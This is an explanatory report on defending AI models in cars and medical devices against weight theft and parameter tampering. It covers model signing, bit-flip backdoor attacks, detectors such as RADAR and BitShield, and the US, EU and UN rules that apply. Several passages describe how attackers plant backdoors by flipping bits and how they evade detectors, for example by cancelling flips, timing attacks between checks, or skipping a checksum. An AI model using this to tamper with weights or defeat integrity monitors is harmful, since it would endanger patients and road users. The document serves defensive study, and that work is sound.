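A carmaker can't limit queries to a model that runs inside the car. Encrypted weights, a verified start-up and decryption inside the chip are still worthwhile because they cost little and can delay a thief by months. Tesla encrypts the key separately for each car, but a thief who defeats one car's protections still gets the model that the others share. A trusted execution environment that isn't designed to resist physical attacks is a weak barrier against an owner with a workbench and plenty of time. The carmaker can use masking if the chip is fast enough, but oblivious memory is too slow for driving. If a competitor puts a suspected copy in its own cars, the carmaker may have to buy one of those cars and get past its software protections to test the model for a watermark.

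## Defences against parameter tampering

A supplier can sign a model's files so that a device rejects them if anyone has changed them in transit. The signature doesn't protect the weights after the device loads them into memory, so the device must also check them while the model is running. Some attacks will get past those checks, so a car or hospital needs a safe way to keep operating when the model is wrong.

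### Signing a model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of them. A device can check a file it receives by comparing the file's hash with one the supplier has published. Because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the published hash, the supplier signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one without the private key.

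The OpenSSF (Open Source Security Foundation), an industry group, points out that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. It released software for signing models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and a standard file format in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the model with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. The list can include weights, configuration files and datasets. To check a model, the software first verifies the signature, then hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the list (*model-signing 1.1.1*, the software's documentation).

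Signing the whole list of file hashes protects more than the weights. If an attacker swaps two class names in a driving model's separate file of class definitions, that file's hash no longer matches the one in the list. The attacker also can't combine new weights with an older file of class definitions, which would be possible if the supplier had signed each file separately.

### What a valid signature leaves open

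A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the files. The OpenSSF format accepts keys that people create for themselves, so an impostor can upload a model under a name one letter different from the real developer's and sign it with their own key. The device or user therefore has to check that the signature comes from the expected signer.

The signature on an old release also stays valid. If a supplier corrects a model that misses a type of fracture, an attacker could reinstall the earlier version, and it would pass the signature check. The device therefore has to refuse any version older than the one installed. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as the model version and the sources of its training data to the format.

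A signature doesn't help if an intruder alters the weights before the supplier signs them. A record of the training data would not reveal the change either, because it describes only the data, not the resulting weights. The supplier can reduce this risk by signing the weights as soon as training ends, checking that signature before each later step, and testing the final version on stored cases.

The check also doesn't detect later changes. If a device verifies a file on disk and then opens it again to load it, an intruder can swap the file between the two steps. Hashing the copy already in memory prevents this, but Rowhammer or a malicious program can still change a weight afterwards. If the device compiles the model for its own graphics chip, the device itself has to hash the compiled version and keep that hash where other software can't change it. These checks all rely on a verified start-up,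 because an attacker who controls the checking program can make it accept any model.

### How far a car travels between checks

The simplest way to detect changes to the weights in memory is to hash them again at regular intervals. If a driving model takes up 100 megabytes and a spare processor core can hash 1 gigabyte per second, each check takes 0.1 seconds. In that time, a model that handles 20 images per second processes two, and a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 3 metres.

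If the software checks the parameters every ten seconds, the car can travel up to 300 metres between checks. In the STAFI simulations, the first hazard occurred an average of 3.6 seconds after the bits flipped. If the bits flip at a random time, there is only a 36% chance that the next check will begin within 3.6 seconds. An attacker who knows the schedule can flip the bits just after a check.

Checking continuously would detect a change within about 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres of driving, but would keep the core constantly busy. A smaller model takes less time to check. The 5.8 million weights in openpilot's Supercombo take up about 23 megabytes at 32 bits each, so the same core could hash them in less than half the time between two images.

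A radiology service has a much easier task because it can delay its answer by 0.1 seconds. It should check the weights after the model has processed the scan and before releasing the result, because checking only beforehand would miss a bit that flipped during the calculation.

### Checking weights as the chip reads them

A device can avoid the gap between checks by testing each group of weights whenever the processor fetches it from memory. The test has to be much quicker than a cryptographic hash. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) adds up the weights in each group and keeps only two bits about the sum. It divides the sum by 128 and by 256, rounds both results down, and records whether each is odd or even.

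RADAR adds up the weights in a group, divides the sum by 128 and by 256, rounds both results down, and checks whether each is odd or even. For example, the 8-bit weights 3, 10, −5 and 20 add up to 28, so both results are 0, which is even. Flipping the top bit of the 3 turns it into −125 and the sum into −100. Both results are then −1, which is odd, so RADAR detects the change. A single top-bit flip always changes the sum by 128, which changes the first result by 1 and switches it between odd and even.

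An attacker could hide this flip with a second one. Flipping the top bit of the −5 turns it into 123, which brings the sum back to 28. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. If it reverses the −5, the sum is 38 before the two flips and −218 after, so the second result changes from even to odd. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory, so an attacker can't easily tell which ones belong together.

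Li and colleagues simulated 100 attacks on an 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-18, each flipping ten bits. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips. About 9% of the flips in such attacks hit a bit below the top one, and flipping the second-highest bit changes the result of RADAR's check only about half the time, which would explain most of the misses. One detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, so very few of these attacks would go unnoticed.

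RADAR can also repair some of the damage by setting every weight in a suspect group to zero. Most weights are already close to zero, so this does less harm than leaving one very large wrong value. Ten bit flips reduced the model's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. The repair raised it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The abstract gives a figure above 69%, but the detailed results don't support it.

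With groups of 512, the stored results take up 5.6 kilobytes, and the simulated processor took 1.8% longer per image. A standard error-detecting code took almost 10% longer and needed 36.4 kilobytes. The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the key or the grouping. On a smaller network, this attacker added ten flips meant to cancel out the first ten, but RADAR still detected about the same share of flips as before. Avoiding the top bit works better for the attacker but takes about 30 flips instead of ten. A third stored bit per group detects those flips as well.

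These findings assume that the attacker can't reach the stored results in on-chip memory or take control of the operating system. GPUBreach gave the attacker root access, so the second assumption would not hold on a computer vulnerable to it. *BARE-AI* (2026) instead uses performance monitors built into AI chips to look for bit flips, on the grounds that the monitors are not exposed to the same attacks as the weights.

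Checking only the most sensitive layers saves time but can miss attacks on other layers. A method called HashTag chooses which layers to check by calculating how strongly each one affects the model's errors. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) describes an attack that chooses its targets by the size of the weights instead, so it may hit layers that HashTag leaves unchecked.

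### Denying the attacker a fixed target

Attacks that plant a backdoor or cause a single chosen error often depend on flipping bits in one particular layer, such as the last. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes that layer less important by attaching small extra classifiers to earlier layers, so the model can answer before reaching the end.

For each image, Aegis picks three to five of these exits at random. It uses the answer from the first one whose confidence passes a threshold of 80% to 95%, depending on the model. If none passes, it uses the answer from the last one it picked. An attacker who has changed the final layer therefore affects only the images that reach it. The researchers also train the extra classifiers on the outputs of a deliberately damaged model, so that these classifiers learn to give correct answers despite some errors in earlier layers.

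They tested Aegis on two architectures and four sets of everyday images. The table shows how often, in per cent, each attack produced the attacker's chosen answer after at most 50 flips. Each range covers all eight combinations of architecture and image set.

| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, attacker knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT: backdoor through the last layer | 64–100 | 10–36 | 27–58 |
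| TA-LBF: one chosen image | 52–100 | 0.3–20 | 10–61 |
| ProFlip: backdoor through any layer | 77–99 | 16–34 | 26–44 |

To resist an attacker who knows the defence, Aegis has to choose its early exits from the network at random. With fixed exit rules, such an attacker succeeded with 78% to 100% of the images chosen for TA-LBF. Aegis makes success less likely, but a backdoor that works a quarter of the time is still dangerous in a car. Flipping more bits also helps the attacker. With 500 flips, ordinary ProFlip succeeded 58% of the time in the only combination tested.

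Aegis lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and makes the model faster, since most images exit before the final layer. On two small computers, the average image took 46% to 59% of the usual time. The extra classifiers enlarged one network from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes and a much smaller one from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. A hospital might also object that the same scan can get different answers on different runs.

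*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) also relies on randomness. It adds random dummy operations to the model's calculations, which turns carefully chosen flips into random ones. How much this helps depends on how well the model tolerates random flips. Galil and colleagues found that the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B still got 70% of mathematics problems right after 27 random sign flips, down from 78%, but one random flip in a top exponent bit reduced its score to 6%. The method therefore looks more promising for models that store their weights as integers, which have no exponent.

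### Protecting a compiled model

Some devices run a model as a compiled program, which contains the instructions for the calculation as well as the weights. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues flipped the instruction bits of 13 compiled image classifiers one at a time. On average, 2.9% of these bits could each reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, usually by making it give nearly every image the same label. Models with quantised weights still had more than 11,000 such bits each.

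These flips can also disable a defence. In one example, a single flip made a function end early. If a checksum comparison had come later in that function, the program would have skipped it.

The BitShield defence has two parts. The first calculates a checksum of the instructions before each layer and deliberately crashes the program if the checksum is wrong. The second monitors the model's behaviour by calculating, for each image, how sensitive the answer is to changes in the last layer's weights. It measures this by how far such changes would push the answer towards an even guess between all classes, and raises an alarm if the total sensitivity is well outside the range found on the training images.

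To protect the second part, BitShield scrambles some of the numbers it needs, using the correct checksum of the instructions as the key. While the model runs, BitShield recalculates the checksum and uses the result to unscramble the numbers. If anyone has changed the instructions, the key is wrong and the calculation produces nonsense. This sets off the alarm, so an attacker can no longer avoid detection just by skipping a single comparison.

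Chen and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the whole design and counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without detection. Without protection, nearly all attacks succeeded. With BitShield, none of the attacks on the instructions succeeded, but 7.5% of those on the weights did. The headline figure of 97.5% of attacks stopped combines two kinds of attack on the instructions with one on the weights. For parameter tampering alone, BitShield stopped 92.5%. When attackers avoided up to 90% of the weight bits most likely to trigger the alarm, their success rate rose to 15.3%.

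Protection made the models 2.5% slower on average and 8.2% slower in the worst case. At the standard setting, it raised no false alarms on ordinary test images. The experiments did not include backdoors that leave accuracy almost unchanged, which may be harder to detect.

The researchers compare their 92.5% with 63.8% for Aegis. The Aegis figure is exactly the average of the 24 results Wang and colleagues published for informed attackers, who planted backdoors and single errors in other models. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would do better against the same attack.

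### Storing weights so that flips do less harm

Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits how much one bit flip can change a weight, but it doesn't make a model safe. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit reduced the accuracy of a language model in a quantised file format from 73.5% to zero. CoarseHammer showed that attackers can target the few parameters that quantised models keep at higher precision. These take up little space, so a supplier could store several copies and use the majority value for each bit.

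A more extreme approach is to allow each weight only two values, −1 and 1. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker then needs 40 to 300 times as many flips to cause general failure. But their tests show that the same change can make it easier to cause a specific error chosen by the attacker. A backdoor took 206 flips in an ordinary model but only 50 in the two-value version. One such method also reduced accuracy by 1 to 11 percentage points before any attack.

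Adjusting the weights afterwards offers little protection either. *BitHydra* (2025) describes an attack that slows down a service by making language models write extremely long answers. The attack still worked after fine-tuning. A method that limits the effect of changed weights helped on only one of three models, and 79% of that model's answers still ran to the maximum length.

Error correction designed for the model can do more. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) deliberately damages each layer to find which ones matter most. It then protects the highest bits of the weights in those layers with check bits, which it hides in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers so that they take up no extra memory. A secret key determines which weights share a set of check bits, so an attacker can't deliberately put too many errors in one set.

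In the strongest version of SANAI, each set protects the top four bits of 12 weights and can correct 12 errors. An attack that flips only sign bits can't overload it, because 12 weights have only 12 sign bits. In one test, 500 chosen flips reduced a ResNet-18 model to 10.1% accuracy, and SANAI restored it to 94.9%. An attacker who knew the code needed 23 times as many errors to do as much damage as on an unprotected model. The check's circuit design adds 0.41% to the area of a small AI accelerator and doesn't delay its calculations.

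Rahaman and colleagues assume that the layers holding the check bits stay undamaged. This matters for their claim that models lose only about one percentage point of accuracy when 12% of the protected bits are wrong. At that rate, about six of the 48 protected bits in each set would be wrong, and up to 12 errors per set can be corrected. If the 88 check bits had errors at the same rate, the set would contain about 16 errors, too many to correct. A few Rowhammer flips would cause a far lower error rate, but an informed attacker could target the check bits.

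### Do identical copies fail together?

A device can also run several models and compare their answers. Suppose three identical copies of the nine-parameter network vote on the example patient, whose score should be 0.49. Flipping the leading bit of the stored 120 lowers the score to −0.43, which sends the patient home.

| Event | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
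| No tampering | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Specialist |
| Bit flip in copy A | −0.43 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Specialist, and a warning |
| Altered update installed in all three | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 | Home, with no warning |

Running three identical copies of a model and taking a majority vote works well against faults that occur independently. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of a fault, at least two fail about three times in a million. But an altered update reaches every copy, so if the chance of receiving one is one in 1,000, adding copies doesn't reduce it. The copies also share any backdoor, so they will all react to its trigger. An intruder with root access to the computer can edit all three copies or change the program that counts the votes.

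The copies should therefore be in separate memory chips and, if possible, on separate computers. Weak memory cells differ from chip to chip, so a Rowhammer attacker would struggle to make the same change in two copies.

A second model can reveal an altered update only if it differs from the first and reaches the device by another route. A separately trained model doesn't contain the first one's altered weights, but an intruder in the supplier's development system could alter both if the same staff and keys release them. Different models also sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong. If two radiology models agree on 95% of scans, a clinic that sends 200 scans a day has ten disagreements a day to review. Identical copies should always give the same answer, so any disagreement between them is a strong sign of a fault.

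### Test inputs and limits on outputs

A device can check a model by giving it an input with a known answer. The device should compare the exact score, not just the decision. If the lowest bit of the stored 120 flips, the score rises from 0.494 to 0.501, but the example patient still goes to the specialist, so checking only the decision would miss the change.

One test input is not enough to check every weight. For a spot with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the second unit outputs zero, so an attacker could change the weight of −0.7 that follows it to any value without changing the score. The supplier has to choose inputs that together use every unit, including units that ordinary images rarely activate, because a backdoor may depend on one of those. Li and colleagues cite a scheme that uses specially chosen inputs and can detect small changes in the weights.

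Known-answer tests are especially useful to a hospital that rents a model in the cloud, because the hospital can send a stored scan and check the output without access to the weights. In a car, running one test image for every 20 camera images would take about 5% of the model's time. The tests should change regularly, because an attacker who knows them can look for bit flips that don't change the model's answers to them.

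Limits on outputs catch impossible values. If a driving model estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away in one image and 45 metres away in the next, 0.05 seconds later, that car would have to be pulling away at 300 metres per second, so the software can reject the new value. It can't reject an error that grows by a few centimetres per image, or one that was there when the other car first appeared. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, commands within openpilot's limits still caused hazards in most runs. Comparing the camera's estimate with radar would catch more of these errors.

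A hospital can also set limits, such as a maximum dose for each drug. These would stop a language model from recommending ten times the right amount, but not from recommending an ordinary dose of the wrong drug.

### What to do after an alarm

Li and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to an alarm by stopping its decisions, loading clean weights or handing over to a second system. The best choice depends on what happens if the model gives no answer.

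| Response | Diagnostic tool | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | A radiologist reads the scan without it | No new steering path |
| Load clean weights | A short delay | A few metres without new outputs, if storage is fast |
| Set suspect weights to zero | Unnecessary risk of a wrong diagnosis | May help until clean weights are ready |
| Switch to a second system | Useful if delays are dangerous | Essential if no driver can take over |

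Reloading 100 megabytes of parameters from storage at 1 gigabyte per second and then hashing them takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. Reloading is a good first response to a single flipped bit, but it fails if the stored copy is also wrong, and an attacker who is still hammering the memory may flip the same bit again. After repeated alarms, the car should stop using the model.

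At 30 metres per second, a car would travel 75 metres before a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react took over. A robotaxi has to stop without help, and braking gently at 3 metres per second squared takes ten seconds and 150 metres. It has to follow its lane and avoid other cars throughout, so the backup system needs its own model and must be able to steer as well as brake. Without such a system, BitShield's deliberate crash would be dangerous, because the model would stop producing steering paths while the car was still moving.

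A diagnostic tool can usually withhold its result, but the hospital's software has to handle the missing result correctly. If the model sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, a scan without a result should not go to the end of the queue, and staff must not mistake a missing warning for a normal result. Some medical devices can't stop running. If a patient monitor's model can no longer be trusted, the monitor should sound an alarm and continue to show the raw measurements.

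An attacker may also set off alarms to shut a service down, so a hospital needs enough radiologists to read urgent scans without the model while engineers restore it.

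## Security rules for medical devices and vehicles

Binding rules for medical devices and cars require suppliers to secure their products, but mostly leave them to work out how to protect a model's parameters. More detailed advice is in voluntary guidance and standards. Because the rules are meant to prevent injuries, they cover tampering much better than theft.

### Medical devices in the United States

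Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, is binding U.S. law. It covers any medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to a cyberattack. A supplier that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and release updates for critical flaws as soon as possible.

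Section 524B doesn't mention AI models, theft or tampering, but the FDA interprets it broadly. Under the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), even a USB port that engineers use only for servicing counts as an ability to connect to the internet. The FDA also draws on a NIST definition of software that includes data stored in hardware, so a file of model weights should count as software. However, the section's duties arise only when a supplier submits an application, so a model authorised before the section took effect on 29 March 2023 isn't covered until the supplier next has to apply. The FDA still has its general powers over unsafe devices.

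*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* is the FDA's guidance on what to put in an application. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, is final but not binding. It explicitly covers devices that contain AI and cloud services, and several of its recommendations can be applied to model parameters. It recommends that a device check that software and configuration files are authentic before using them, refuse to return to older versions, and verify the integrity of stored data and running code. The FDA also warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, a type of error-detecting code. These checks catch accidental errors, but an attacker who changes the weights can recalculate the code to match.

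The FDA is less concerned with theft. It recommends keeping data confidential if its disclosure could harm patients, and it excludes business risks from its safety assessment. The assessment therefore doesn't cover a supplier's lost sales, but it might cover the risk that a thief uses the weights to craft misleading scans. The guidance also recommends that suppliers explain how to erase proprietary data and software from a device before disposal, which would stop the buyer of a used scanner from reading the model off its disk.

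One FDA recommendation could make tampering in the supplier's own systems harder to spot. The FDA lists an algorithm change as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the architecture, software structure and connectivity stay the same, and accepts shorter security documentation for it. New weights for the same network would seem to qualify. Shorter documentation is reasonable for routine retraining, but weights with a backdoor would fit the same description.

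The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) names model theft. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, it asks suppliers to address "model inversion/stealing" as well as data poisoning, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. That list does not include changing the stored weights of a finished device, though doing so could cause some of the listed problems.

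The FDA also wants suppliers to record model versions and explain any difference between the version they tested and the one they released. This would help an investigator determine which weights a hospital should have, but suppliers can report only the differences they know about.

The FDA has marked the draft "not for implementation", and there appears to be no final version yet. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise the draft during the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

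### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has been binding since May 2021. Its Annex I requires suppliers to take account of information security when they develop software, and to protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. The access requirement covers an intruder who rewrites a radiology model's weights, but not a customer who copies the model through ordinary queries. The regulation doesn't mention model theft.

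Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This would cover a changed weight however the attacker reached it. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against particular attacks, including model poisoning and "confidentiality attacks". In the Act, model poisoning means tampering with pre-trained components used in training, so a weight changed on a hospital's server falls under the general requirement instead. The Act doesn't define confidentiality attacks, but they presumably include model extraction.

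Recital 115 of the Act, which explains the duties of companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, mentions "model theft" and securing model weights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, must check it before sale. Article 15 doesn't apply to this software yet because the Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Models already on sale by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices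 to the part of the Act that covers cars, where Article 15 has no direct effect.

### Vehicles that need type approval

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker can sell cars built to it, a process called type approval. UN Regulations 155 and 156 set security conditions for type approval in the countries that apply them. In the EU, they have covered new designs since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024.

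Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage cyber risks throughout a car's life and to equip its cars to detect and prevent attacks. Annex 5 lists threats the maker has to consider, including the extraction of proprietary software from a car, which the annex calls product piracy. It also lists overwriting a car's software, altering an update before release, and falsifying the parameters of important functions such as braking. "Parameters" here means settings, such as the threshold for inflating an airbag, not weights learned in training. But a driving model is software, so the list still covers stealing or altering one.

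Regulation 156 governs software updates and defines software as digital data and instructions, which includes weights. The carmaker must protect updates against tampering and keep a register of approved software versions with data for checking their integrity, such as hashes. The regulation also provides for an identification number that inspectors can read from the car to see which approved software it has. Because this number is only a label, it stays the same if someone changes a weight in the car, and an inspector who reads it won't detect the change. Comparing the weights with the registered hash would reveal the change, but Regulation 156 doesn't require the car to do this while it is driving.

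Two international standards add detail, but neither is binding in itself. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, describes how to identify threats to a vehicle, rate the possible harm and choose protections. Carmakers often use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. It requires them to rate harm to road users, but they can choose whether to include the loss of a valuable model to a competitor.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including design errors and random hardware faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a steering model. Deliberate tampering by an attacker falls mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, even if it flips the same bit and has the same effect on steering.

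Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI systems in type-approved cars from nearly all the high-risk duties, including those in Article 15. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the EU's vehicle laws. Until those rules exist, a carmaker's security duties come from the UN regulations.

### Vehicles in the United States

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without prior government approval. None of these standards covers cybersecurity or the weights of a driving model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, published voluntary cybersecurity guidance in 2022.

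NHTSA has binding powers over safety defects, and a security flaw can count as one. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep through its internet connection, although no criminal was known to have done the same. California also requires makers of driverless cars to certify that the cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks.

Federal law also forbids carmakers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. This is close to a ban on tampering, but it doesn't apply to owners who alter their own cars, and it protects a driving model only if a safety standard requires the function the model performs.

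### Which rules name theft or tampering

| Rule | Binding | Model theft | Parameter tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | Not named | Implied by the duty to keep devices secure |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Implied if disclosure could harm patients | Implied by checks on software and data |
| FDA draft on AI devices | No | Named | Not named for finished devices |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Not named | Implied by protection against unauthorised access |
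| AI Act, Article 15 | For medical devices, from August 2028 | Implied by "confidentiality attacks" | Covered as an attempt to alter performance |
| UN Regulation 155 | Where adopted | Named for software in general | Named for software and settings |
| UN Regulation 156 | Where adopted | Not covered | Implied by protection of updates and versions |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Implied by the general method | Implied by the general method |
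| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Not covered | Covers accidental changes, not mainly attacks |
| US vehicle defect law | Yes | Not covered | Implied if it reveals a safety defect |

Suppliers can meet many of these duties by signing and encrypting models and verifying the start-up software, but none of the binding rules in the table requires a particular method for protecting weights.

### When the weights no longer match

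Suppose a supplier's routine check shows that a radiology model in one hospital no longer has the weights the authorities approved. The cause could be an attack, a failed update, a memory fault or fine-tuning by a hospital engineer. The supplier should have the hospital stop using the model, then save the altered file and the logs before reinstalling the correct weights, because reinstalling may destroy the evidence. A carmaker that finds the same problem in a driving model faces different deadlines and a different authority.

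| | Who must detect it | Who must report it, and when | Who must correct it | New approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | The supplier, through its plan for monitoring flaws and attacks | The supplier tells the FDA within 30 days if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, or within 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | The supplier | Not for restoring the authorised weights |
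| EU hospital | The supplier, through its monitoring after sale | The supplier tells the national authority within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, 10 days if someone may have died from it, or 2 days for a serious public health threat | The supplier | Not for restoring the approved weights |
| Car in the EU | The carmaker, under Regulation 155 | The carmaker tells the authorities immediately if the risk is serious, and otherwise includes attacks in a report at least once a year | The carmaker | Not for restoring the approved weights |
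| US car | No explicit duty to check | The carmaker tells NHTSA within 5 working days of deciding that there is a safety defect | The carmaker, free of charge | None, because carmakers certify their own vehicles |

No binding duty to detect problems expressly requires anyone to compare weights, so a supplier that never checks them may not learn of the change until a doctor or driver complains. Within 10 working days, US hospitals must tell the supplier about any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and must also report deaths to the FDA. But a hospital is unlikely to connect a missed tumour with a changed weight.

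Under the FDA's reporting rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended, whatever the reason, so the supplier doesn't have to prove an attack before it reports. It is harder to determine whether the altered weights were dangerous. The supplier can run stored scans with confirmed diagnoses through the original and altered versions of the model and compare the results, but this may take longer than the 5 working days allowed in urgent cases. EU law requires the supplier to report within the deadline even if it is unsure whether the incident qualifies as reportable.

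Correcting the model can create a second reporting duty. A US supplier must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting a correction that reduces a risk to health. Under its 2016 guidance on security after sale, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce this requirement if nobody has died or suffered serious harm and the supplier meets three conditions. The supplier must tell customers about the flaw within 30 days, fix it within 60 days and belong to an organisation that shares information about threats.

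Restoring the old weights needs no new approval, since the device is again the one the authority assessed. If the supplier retrains the model to limit the damage from the same attack, it may need a new FDA authorisation or the agreement of its EU notified body. In the United States, the supplier can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes to the model, and the FDA reviews it with the original application. Changes that follow an authorised plan need no new application, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the final guidance on these plans to August 2025. An update made under a plan may also explain, without tampering, why a model doesn't match the supplier's list of authorised versions, if the supplier forgot to update the list.

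If retraining a car's model changes an approved function such as steering, the approval authority may have to extend the car's type approval. A US carmaker can release the retrained model once it is satisfied that the car still meets federal standards.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device already in use in a way that may affect its compliance can take on the manufacturer's duties. A hospital that fine-tunes a supplier's model without permission might therefore have to show that the altered model is safe, even if the change made it more accurate on local scans.

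A carmaker's duty to recall cars probably depends on whether one vehicle or a whole fleet is at risk. If an owner installed altered weights in a single car, US law would probably not treat this as the carmaker's defect. But if the altered weights arrived through the carmaker's update server, or if a flaw lets strangers replace the weights in every car of that model, the carmaker would probably have to recall all the affected cars, as Fiat Chrysler did.

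### When a thief leaves the weights unchanged

A radiology model still works as intended after someone copies its weights, so a supplier that finds a copy for sale online has no malfunction to report to the FDA and no incident to report under the Medical Device Regulation. The supplier might still have to fix the flaw that let the thief in. A carmaker that knows of a theft would have to include it in its report under Regulation 155 if the thief attacked one of its vehicles.

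The EU's NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law, may fill part of this gap. It requires medium-sized and large makers of medical devices and vehicles to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Severe financial loss can make an incident significant, so the theft of a company's most valuable model could qualify even if it endangers no one.

A model's owner usually has to rely on trade secret law and contracts to recover losses from theft. These work well against an employee who uploads the weights to a private account. They are less certain to work against a paying customer who copies the model through queries, because US law doesn't treat reverse engineering by itself as an improper way to learn a trade secret. EU law also allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A supplier that rents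 out its model should therefore have a contract that forbids customers to train a copy on the model's answers.
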